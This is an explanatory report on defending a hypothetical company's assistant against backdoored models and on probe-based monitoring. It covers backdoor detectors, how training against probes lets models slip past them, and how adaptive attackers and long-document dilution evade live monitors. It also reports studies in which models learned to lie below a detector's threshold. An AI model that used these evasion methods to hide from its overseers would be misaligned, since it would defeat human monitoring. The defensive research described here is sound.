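The detector finds the smallest β at which the model's answer becomes k. In one clean model, two averages of this value were 0.44 and 0.52, so the answer changed when the mix was about half and half. With a backdoor, the average rose to 0.65 under one type of attack and fell to 0.17 under another. BARBIE needs no images, because it works backwards from the model's later layers to find activations that produce each answer. It then flags any model whose values fall outside the range for clean models.

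Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models. For every attack and dataset, it flagged at least 91% of the backdoored models when the trigger worked on any image, and at least 84% when the trigger worked on only one class of image. False positive rates ranged from 0.3% to 3.7%. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes another effective detector for classifiers that doesn't need the training data.

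Marram can't apply BARBIE to its assistant unchanged. A classifier with ten classes has 90 ordered pairs to compare, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion. BARBIE's normal range also came from 60 clean models per dataset, trained on the same data with the same design. The paper reports good results with fewer clean models, but even a handful of clean copies of a large language model would be expensive.

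Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, avoid this search by making the language model reveal its own trigger. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With 510 different settings for picking the next token, the model produces text that often resembles its training data.
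2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in that text.
3. It puts each string in front of simple questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model tends to process a trigger separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the reply moves away from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its replies enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. It found a working trigger in five of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It often doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because part of one can set off the backdoor.

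Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The paper also assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the last step for insecure code used a tool that counts security flaws, so it relied on a prior choice of what to look for. Detecting a backdoor that gave subtly wrong chemical advice would require a different measure.

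The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context and backdoors that left no memorised examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own models and found only weak evidence of memorisation, although their method could amplify it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

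In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to describe their own hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of one base model, each to have a known behaviour, and trained a single small add-on to the weights that made every copy report its own behaviour. The add-on can also get a new model fine-tuned from the same base to report behaviours that were not in the add-on's training data.

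On a benchmark of 56 models trained to have hidden faults and not to confess them, an AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. In a separate test, the adapter exposed covert fine-tuning at least once in seven of nine models. But the benchmark counted a success if any one of the investigator's ten guesses was right, so a human auditor could be left with up to nine wrong ones. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate, because the adapter tends to report behaviours from its own training that the model being examined doesn't have.

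For two test behaviours, the adapter prompted correct reports in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning, but in 8% and 10% when it was in the base model from the start. The adapter would therefore help Marram more against tampering by its data supplier than by its weight supplier.

The detectors differ a good deal in the access they assume:

| Detector | What the defender must have | Use to Marram |
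|---|---|---|
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The suspect's activations, a clean reference model and ordinary prompts | Good, if it can find a reference it trusts |
| Anthropic's 2024 probe | Activations on an input that contains the trigger | Only as a live monitor, or with lucky test inputs |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model and some clean models of the same kind | None for a language model |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files, plus a measure of the bad behaviour if it varies | Good, both on the download and after fine-tuning |
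| Shenoy and colleagues | The base model's weights and hundreds of copies with known behaviours, or a ready-made adapter | Only if someone has published an adapter for its base model |

A supplier who knows which detector Marram uses may be able to train around it. Some of the researchers tested their detectors against such attackers. BARBIE flagged 99.98% of models on average when attackers tried to evade it, and an attacker who knew Haselhorst and colleagues' method, but not their prompts, could not evade it without weakening the backdoor. These results are encouraging, but defenders who design their own test attacks may overlook better ones. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that activation-based detectors can miss a backdoor when the attacker controls training.

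A clean scan is therefore only modest evidence that a model has no backdoor. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a broader defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes the scanner as a valuable layer, but argues that it cannot certify a large frontier model. The largest model in the scanner's tests had 14 billion parameters.

A positive result is easier to act on. Marram should investigate and, if the trigger works, discard the model rather than try to train the backdoor out. Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors from its sleeper agents. A later technique has improved removal in tests, but Marram can avoid relying on it by choosing another supplier.

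### When a backdoor can be detected at all

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but some backdoors are out of reach of any practical detector. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues. It shows that an attacker can build a backdoored model that no efficient defender can tell from the original, even with full access to the weights. That proof concerns a defender who must judge the model as a whole. Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier job, which is to judge whether one particular input is the trigger. They define it as a game:

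1. The attacker chooses a normal function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, now knowing the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must work out which.

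The defender sees the function's full description and can win half the time by guessing. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the normal and backdoored functions mirror images, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the functions are. Flexibility here means the VC dimension, d: the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best winning probability the defender can guarantee is

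max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Suppose d is 1,000. A backdoor that changes one answer in a million is then almost always detectable, while one that changes one in a thousand may not be.

The rarer backdoor is easier to catch because a function has to be strange to make so narrow an exception. The defender can take small samples of the suspect model's answers, which will rarely include an altered one, and use each sample to predict the answer on the input in question. If most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input.

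That strategy takes too long to run in general, but it becomes practical for functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For general circuits of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing, given standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the special case.

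This is a worst-case result. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, though a trained network could well be obscure in a looser sense. The proof rules out a scanner that is both fast and guaranteed to work on every model, but it doesn't show that Marram's scan will fail.

A defender can sometimes do better by looking at how a function reaches its answers than by learning from the answers alone. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a final answer. A backdoored tree needs a long series of questions to single out the rare inputs that trigger the backdoor. In a tree with 1,000 final answers, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 questions or more, so a defender can reject inputs that take that long.

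Checking each component for unusual activity doesn't always work. The paper gives an example, due to Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. Even on that input, each component receives only patterns that are common on ordinary inputs, so a monitor that checks components one by one would miss the backdoor. A defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, and nobody yet knows how to do that for large neural networks in general.

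Even the positive results should be applied cautiously, because the theorems assume a random trigger and a malicious supplier would choose its own. The same problem arises when a model learns by itself to behave well only during training, the case that motivated Christiano and colleagues. They consider learning a cleaner copy an unsatisfying defence in that case, since a similar learning process produced the fault.

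They are more hopeful about giving the defender information on how the model was made. In their proof, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger. By analogy, the training data and other records of the training process might expose a backdoor hidden in the finished weights. Marram has that information for its fine-tuning, so it should keep the conversations, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. For the open-weight model it has only the finished file, which is a good reason to prefer a developer that publishes its training data.

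## Using a monitor's scores in training without losing the monitor

Marram can also damage its own inspection without any malicious supplier. If it penalises the model for high probe scores during fine-tuning, the scores will fall, but Marram won't be able to tell from them whether the model has stopped writing harmful answers or has only shifted its activations so that the probe no longer flags them.

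Shifting every activation by the same amount is enough to make the three-number probe from earlier miss a harmful request. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged a request that scored 0.6 and passed one that scored 0.05. Suppose the first request is harmful and the second harmless. Suppose also that training shifts every activation by the probe's coefficients with their signs reversed, (−0.8, −0.3, 0.4), and the later layers adjust so that the text stays the same. Both scores fall by 0.89, to −0.29 and −0.84, so the probe flags neither request. The scores are still as far apart as before, and a threshold of −0.5 would separate them again.

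This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Frozen probes and updated probes

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested whether training can avoid this outcome. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probe scores were the only signal for making three models safer. Each training step went like this:

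1. The model answered 16 prompts, half of them chosen to draw out harmful or dishonest answers.
2. One or more probes scored the activations on every token of the answers.
3. The software adjusted a small add-on to the model's weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model is far from what the researchers want.
4. The researchers either left the probes frozen or updated them on the changed model's activations.

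The loss has two parts:

L = L_probe + β·L_KL

L_probe is the average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's score and a positive score means harm. A token with z = 0.5 has a penalty of 1.5, and a token with z = −1.2 has none, because 1 − 1.2 is below zero. If the answer had only these two tokens, L_probe would be 0.75. The penalty disappears only when the score reaches −1, so a token that scores just below zero is still penalized. With several probes, L_probe adds their penalties for each token.

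L_KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary requests, and β sets its weight in the total. With β = 4 and L_KL = 0.05, the total here would be 0.95. This term keeps the model from lowering its probe scores by losing its other abilities.

For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which had no training in refusing requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusals. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, BeaverTails. An automated grader then scored each model's replies to 40 harmful requests that had played no part in training, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful):

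| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, L_probe fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Much as in the three-number example, the activations for harmful and harmless answers both moved across the fixed boundary but stayed distinguishable from each other. The updated linear probes turned by as much as 90 degrees to follow the activations. When a probe is updated this way, shifting the activations no longer lowers the loss, and writing a different answer becomes the easier way to lower it. The researchers needed no new labels to update the probes, because they ran the same labelled answers through the changed model. Fitting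 a new probe after each step gave broadly similar results.

In the honesty experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one updated linear probe and to 75% with a set of them. The answers stayed coherent, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

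The researchers then fitted new linear probes on the trained models. The harmfulness probes reached an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and the honesty probes reached 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99. So the training had not removed the information that a monitor needs.

This result is encouraging but limited, because the main test used answers from the dataset that had supplied the probes' examples, not answers written by the trained models. It shows that a model still represents harmful text written by others differently from harmless text. A harmful answer that the model itself had learned to write to evade the training probes might be harder to catch. On MASK, fresh probes scored only 0.69–0.72 after training, compared with 0.73 before, so training did little damage to a monitor that was already poor on those prompts.

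The trained models also responded oddly to harmful requests, and explicitly refused at most 1% of them. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers contained placeholders instead of the harmful details, or broke down into repetition, especially on Mistral. The loss penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. Such answers could be dangerous at Marram, where a chemist who asks about a hazardous procedure might receive plausible instructions for something else instead of a clear refusal.

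The improvement also did not last. After further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning left the standard Llama model, with its ordinary refusal training, at about 0.12. A company that fine-tunes its model every few months would have to repeat the probe training, or at least the tests, each time.

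### How the score enters training

In these experiments, the training software passed gradients through the probe, meaning it used the probe's formula to calculate which changes to the weights would lower the score. This gives the training process exact information about how to get the model past the probe. A developer can instead use the score as a reward. The model tries out answers, and training makes the well-scored ones more likely without any information about which activations would have scored better.

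Whether training uses the probe's score as a reward or backpropagates through the probe may matter more than whether the probe is refitted. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), training with gradients through the probe reduced the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used in training. When they used the same probe as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86.

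After 400 updates through the probe, the original probe on Mistral fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly fitted probes still reached 0.83–0.87. But the original probes lost accuracy from about the sixth layer onwards, even though the penalty applied only at layer 19, so Marram couldn't protect itself by keeping a spare probe at another layer.

Developers can also use a probe's scores to choose training examples. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small Gemma model write five replies to each toxic comment, then trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when they used an ordinary text classifier to choose the pairs instead.

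Surprisingly, the monitors lost more accuracy when the text classifier chose the pairs than when the probe did. Probes that had played no part in training had an AUROC of 0.87 after the classifier chose the pairs, compared with 0.94 after the probe did. Refitting didn't help in the classifier's case, where new probes reached only 0.77. These results come from one run of a billion-parameter model, and Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they are noisy. Still, they suggest a probe can lose accuracy even when it played no part in training, so Marram should recheck its probe after any fine-tuning.

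Another option is to compute the reward without using the trained model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to make fewer false claims by rewarding it for correcting or withdrawing them. They judged its corrections with probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the trained model's text. The trained model therefore could not earn more reward by changing its activations alone.

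In Prasad and colleagues' study, false claims fell by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer of them unaided. The rest came from a system that detected doubtful claims during use and had the model revise them. After 360 training steps, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. The researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method. They also used the same AI grader to label the probes' examples and to measure the final result. They checked its labels by hand, but a systematic error that those checks missed would have affected both.

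Even with a frozen copy, training can still change the model's wording. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers and trained a lie detector on a small part of it. Simulated raters then valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the detector caught at −1 and a lie it missed at 2. They trained Llama models on the resulting preferences and measured how often the models lied.

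The outcome depended on the detector's recall. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from the rewards, training against a detector with 95% recall produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers. With 57% recall, the model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. The share of lies jumped to more than 85% once recall dropped below about 75%. Training on a fixed set of answer pairs gave the model less chance to discover what the detector missed, and kept lies below 25% at realistic levels of recall. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also helped reduce lying.

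Cundy and Gleave designed their raters to reward lying, so the 93% figure doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary training. But human raters do sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. If Marram's raters do too, training with a mediocre detector may teach the model which falsehoods the detector misses.

A monitor can degrade even while the model behaves well. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used probes to stop models from cheating on the scoring of their tasks. One probe, fitted on outputs from three earlier training runs, suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in new runs that differed mainly in data order. In the new runs, however, the activations drifted as much as they did with a less suitable probe. Only the repeats avoided this, and few developers can afford to train twice to get a probe that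 fits the run exactly.

### Whether to keep interpretability out of training

Some people would rule all of this out. In 2025 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The objection is that these tools give a developer an independent test of a model, and if the developer trains on the test and the bad results disappear, it can no longer tell whether the bad behaviour disappeared too.

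Training on a monitor can make models safer on average but make those that pass the monitor more likely to be dangerous. Suppose 20% of the models that Marram might release are dangerous, and its monitor flags 90% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. If Marram uses the monitor only for testing, about 2.5% of the models that pass are dangerous. Now suppose Marram trains on the monitor instead, which halves the share of dangerous models to 10% but leads every model to pass. Then 10% of the models that pass are dangerous, about four times the share with testing alone.

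If Marram also has an equally good second monitor that the training hasn't affected, only about 1.1% of the models that pass it are dangerous, which is better than under either of the other policies. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether Marram can expect to have such a monitor after training.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* argues that developers can train on a monitor's scores without losing the monitor, and that the real danger is training on every reliable method and leaving none that still works. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* more tentatively favours being more open to training on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, while accepting that this also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour. Developers already rely on such stand-ins whenever they train on human ratings, so imperfection alone can't be a reason to exclude probes. Unlike human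 ratings, though, probes are what the developer is counting on to expose a model that has learned to please its raters.

Critics worry that training a model against repeatedly refitted probes pushes it to become unreadable by any probe. To get past a frozen probe, a model only has to shift its representations, and someone can fit a new probe afterwards. There is little sign so far that refitting makes models unreadable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh probes worked well after 50 steps, though some later layers became harder to read when the researchers replaced the probe at every step. But 50 steps is a short run, and the small models were not designed to hide anything.

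The evidence is against a complete ban, but it supports much of the worry behind one, since frozen probes with gradients and lie detectors with low recall both failed in the way critics predicted. Probes are most useful in training when a fault doesn't show in the output, as with some kinds of deception, but a developer would also find it hardest to notice in those cases that the training had gone wrong. People can judge responses to harmful chemistry requests by reading them, so Marram could train on ordinary examples of refusals for those requests and keep its probe for monitoring.

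Companies already face this choice or soon will. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* sets out a long-term aim of using interpretability to control what models learn. The company has also announced a private test version of a training platform, and it has reproduced its probe-reward method on that platform.

### Checking that the monitor still works

If Marram does train on its probe, it can reduce the risk by planning the checks before it starts:

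1. **Keep one monitor out.** Nobody should use its scores to train the model, adjust the settings or choose between versions, because picking the version with the lowest score also favours models that evade it. This monitor should differ from the training probe in more than its layer. Marram could label new examples for it, or reserve its NLA for the purpose.
2. **Limit the pressure.** Marram should use the score as a reward or to choose examples, without passing gradients through the probe. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with more than 90% recall on the relevant data and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted model.
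3. **Refit on the current model.** Marram runs its labelled examples through the trained model, fits a new probe and measures it on examples that it held back. Some of these should be answers that the trained model wrote and people labelled, since old examples may not include its new ways of misbehaving.
4. **Judge the behaviour separately.** Reviewers who haven't seen any scores read a random sample of answers to difficult requests. If they find nothing harmful in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.
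5. **Compare the two.** Marram looks at how the scores and the reviewers' verdicts have each changed since before training.

| Original probe's scores | Harm found by reviewers | Likely explanation | What Marram should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The behaviour improved, though the probe may have weakened too | Use the refitted probe from now on |
| Lower | Unchanged | The model has moved out of the probe's view | Go back to the weights saved before training |
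| Unchanged | Lower | The probe is reacting to something other than harm, such as the topic | Refit with harmless examples on the same topics |

The held-out monitor's scores should match the reviewers' judgments. If the monitor detects less harm than the reviewers do, the evasion has spread beyond the probe that Marram trained on. If even a refitted probe can't separate harmful answers from harmless ones, that kind of monitor no longer works for this model, and Marram shouldn't rely on it to justify releasing the model.

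Reviewers can't always recognise a lie, so Marram needs another way to check honesty. It can borrow the method behind MASK and ask the assistant a plain question, such as whether two chemicals are safe to store together, then ask again while posing as a manager who wants to hear "yes". If the answer changes when the facts haven't, Marram has found a dishonest answer without using a probe.

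## Monitoring live requests with probes

Once the assistant is in use, Marram's probe has to score every request as it arrives, and customers will write things that weren't in the probe's training examples. This is distribution shift, a difference between a monitor's training data and the data it receives in use. Some shifts are accidental, as when a customer pastes in an entire laboratory manual. Others come from someone trying to get past the probe.

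*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. Cyberattacks are a hard case because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Marram has a similar problem, since its customers have good reasons to ask about dangerous chemicals.

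### Getting one score from a long request

A probe can score every token, but Marram needs a single score for each request. The simplest choice is the average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose a probe flags a request when the average score of its tokens exceeds 0.5, and that harmful tokens score 3 and harmless ones score −1. A request of 20 tokens, ten of them harmful, averages 1, so the probe flags it. If the same ten tokens are in a 10,000-token document that is otherwise harmless, the average is −0.996 and the request passes. In a document of n tokens, the ten harmful tokens raise the average by 40/n, so their effect shrinks as the document grows.

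Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. In the example, that result is 3, however long the document is. Averaging first makes one stray token with a high score less likely to set off an alarm.

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer harmless text has more chances to score high by accident. The long prompts in Google DeepMind's tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, or 90,000 separate ten-token runs. If each run had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would flag about 9% of harmless prompts of that length. The same arithmetic applies to a task made up of many requests. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false positive rate becomes 40% over ten independent chances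 to raise an alarm.

The test results show both weaknesses. The probes in this table were trained only on short prompts, and the last row shows a language model that was just prompted to classify the request.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight each token gets in the average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
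| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Selected probe, maximum over runs of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The combined error covers all the tests, including short prompts, conversations and disguised attacks. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question that resembles an attack. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that looked like attacks. Marram would want different weights, because a chemistry company whose probe flagged the same share of harmless questions about toxic reagents would soon frustrate its best customers.

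An attention probe trained on long prompts as well did about as well as the selected one, with a combined error of 2.4%, but its training cost 22 times as much. A better design was therefore the cheaper solution, though the researchers had to try many designs to find one. Marram could follow much the same procedure:

1. Collect harmful requests, ordinary traffic, and harmless requests that look harmful. Google DeepMind's training set had only about 3,200 examples.
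2. Record the activations at a middle layer and fit several probe designs, each from several random starting points. The choice of design made over 13 times as much difference to the error as picking the best of 100 starting points.
3. Set the threshold on examples that played no part in the fitting.
4. Test on kinds of input that were missing from both earlier steps, such as very long documents. Without this step, nobody would have discovered that the averaging probe missed nearly every long attack.

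### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

A language model usually copes better with unfamiliar input than a probe does, but running one on every request is expensive. Kramár and colleagues combine the two with a pair of thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the request passes.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides.
- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the system flags the request.

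To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every request to the language model. They then give the probe the requests it scores highest and lowest, where it is most certain, beginning with whichever end adds less error for each language-model call saved. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right about a request that the language model gets wrong.

The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper reports that 8% of requests went to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is far too large to be due to chance.

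Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from every layer and keeps scoring while the model writes its reply. This helps with requests that look innocent until the answer appears. In training, the developers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, again to keep isolated tokens from causing false alarms. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separately trained language model scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

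final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × language model

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language model over every exchange.

Google DeepMind's rule lets the probe flag a request on its own, while Anthropic's requires the language model to check the request first. Anthropic's approach would suit Marram better because nearly all of Marram's requests are scientific, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did. In either system, requests that score below the lower threshold never reach the language model, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but can't catch attacks the probe has missed.

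### Attackers who adapt

A probe designed for long documents is still vulnerable to attackers who study the defence. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite work arguing that this is extremely hard and may be impossible. In one of their tests, another AI model disguised harmful requests as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42% of these requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

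Bailey and colleagues reduced the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%. Their abstract also reports that some probe designs are more robust than others. Evading the monitors can also hurt a model's performance, as it did when a model was writing database code. The paper's suggestions reduce the probes' weakness but don't remove it.

Anthropic's system held up better under attack. Outside testers, who could earn up to $35,000 for a successful method, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No method worked on all eight. The rate of serious weaknesses was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation.

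One discovery is weak evidence for a rate, however. At the old rate, the testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme also found methods that worked across the questions against an earlier two-stage version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

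These tests are not directly comparable with Google DeepMind's, which covered a different kind of harm and a probe that read only the request. Both sets of tests give Marram reason to expect that a determined customer will eventually find something its probe misses, so Marram needs a way to notice when that happens.

### Keeping the threshold in the right place

AUROC, the usual measure of a probe, describes how well the probe ranks requests, but Marram acts on whether a score crosses a threshold. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This is a clear failure even though the test was small, with two fewer positive cases than Gao had planned for. Related probes, with thresholds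 meant to limit false alarms to 10%, had false-alarm rates of 19–20% on the test data.

Marram also needs enough harmless examples to set a threshold. Suppose it flags only requests that score above all of m harmless examples. The actual false positive rate can exceed 1% only if none of the m examples came from the top-scoring 1% of harmless traffic. The chance of that is 0.99ᵐ, which drops below 5% at m = 299. To keep the rate to 5% with the same confidence, 59 examples are enough. The examples must be independent, so fifty questions from one customer about the same experiment count for much less than fifty. They must also resemble the traffic the probe will monitor.

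Even a well-placed threshold can fail when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating the models they monitored. Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43–54% of cases, compared with 1–3% for storing the weights at lower precision. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

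In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and then replaced the models with later public versions. After one update of a Mistral model, the false positive rate rose to 15%. After another, recall fell from 74% to 37%. Checking the AUROC would not have caught these failures, the worst they found, because it fell by less than 0.006 in both cases. Harmful requests still ranked above harmless ones, and only the position of the scores relative to the threshold had changed. The 15% came from turning a base model into an assistant, which is a bigger change than most companies make to a model whose probe is already in use. In a second group of nine updates, four replaced a finished assistant with its successor and five were between stages of training an assistant. The false positive rate at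 least doubled in two of the nine and more than halved in one.

The false positive rate is easy to repair. Marram can keep a set of harmless requests, run them through the updated model, and move the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. In nine test cases, this brought the rate to within about 2% of its target. Duan recommends converting the new activations back into the form the old probe was trained on instead. That restored the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it, but Shire and Kim found that it often left the false positive rate far from its target, so Marram would still have to reset the threshold.

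The stored requests need protection, because whoever can edit them can move the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, an attacker who controlled 1% of the stored set reduced recall to below 2%.

Scores can also change when nobody has updated anything. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, and they round numbers to save memory, so the same request can produce slightly different activations each time. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes across three small models. Changing the batch size or the precision altered 0.076% of the probes' verdicts when they read only the prompt, and 2.8% by the twentieth token of the model's reply.

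Nearly all of that increase came from the model writing different words. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. Where the text diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed by the twentieth token, compared with about 0.15% where it stayed the same. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points because the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. Khatri's probes performed easy tasks, such as recognising spam, and a safety probe with a low false positive rate would probably be more sensitive to rounding differences.

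This matters little for Marram as long as its probe reads only requests. If Marram starts scoring replies too, it should store the exact tokens the model wrote. An analyst investigating an alarm can then rescore those tokens instead of generating a new reply that may not set off the probe.

### Why the number of alarms is a poor warning

*Telling FIBS* (2026) found that larger probes detected sabotage by AI agents better than any text monitor that saw only the agents' actions, at a fraction of the cost, and recommends them for any risky deployment. It also warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Much of that problem arises because harmful behaviour is rare.

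Suppose Marram's customers send 1,000,000 requests a month and 100 of them are harmful. The probe has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Every request it flags goes to a language model, which keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| The probe flags | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| The language model keeps | about 86 | about 100 | about 186 |

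Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms is real. Marram's two analysts would each have to read about 240 a day, and they would soon stop expecting to find anything. The second stage, a language model, leaves them with about 186 a month, nearly half of which are real. But it also discards four or five harmful requests that the probe had caught, so the whole system's recall is about 86%. Marram could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the probe's threshold and paying for more language-model calls. This may be worthwhile because the analysts would never see most of the extra alarms.

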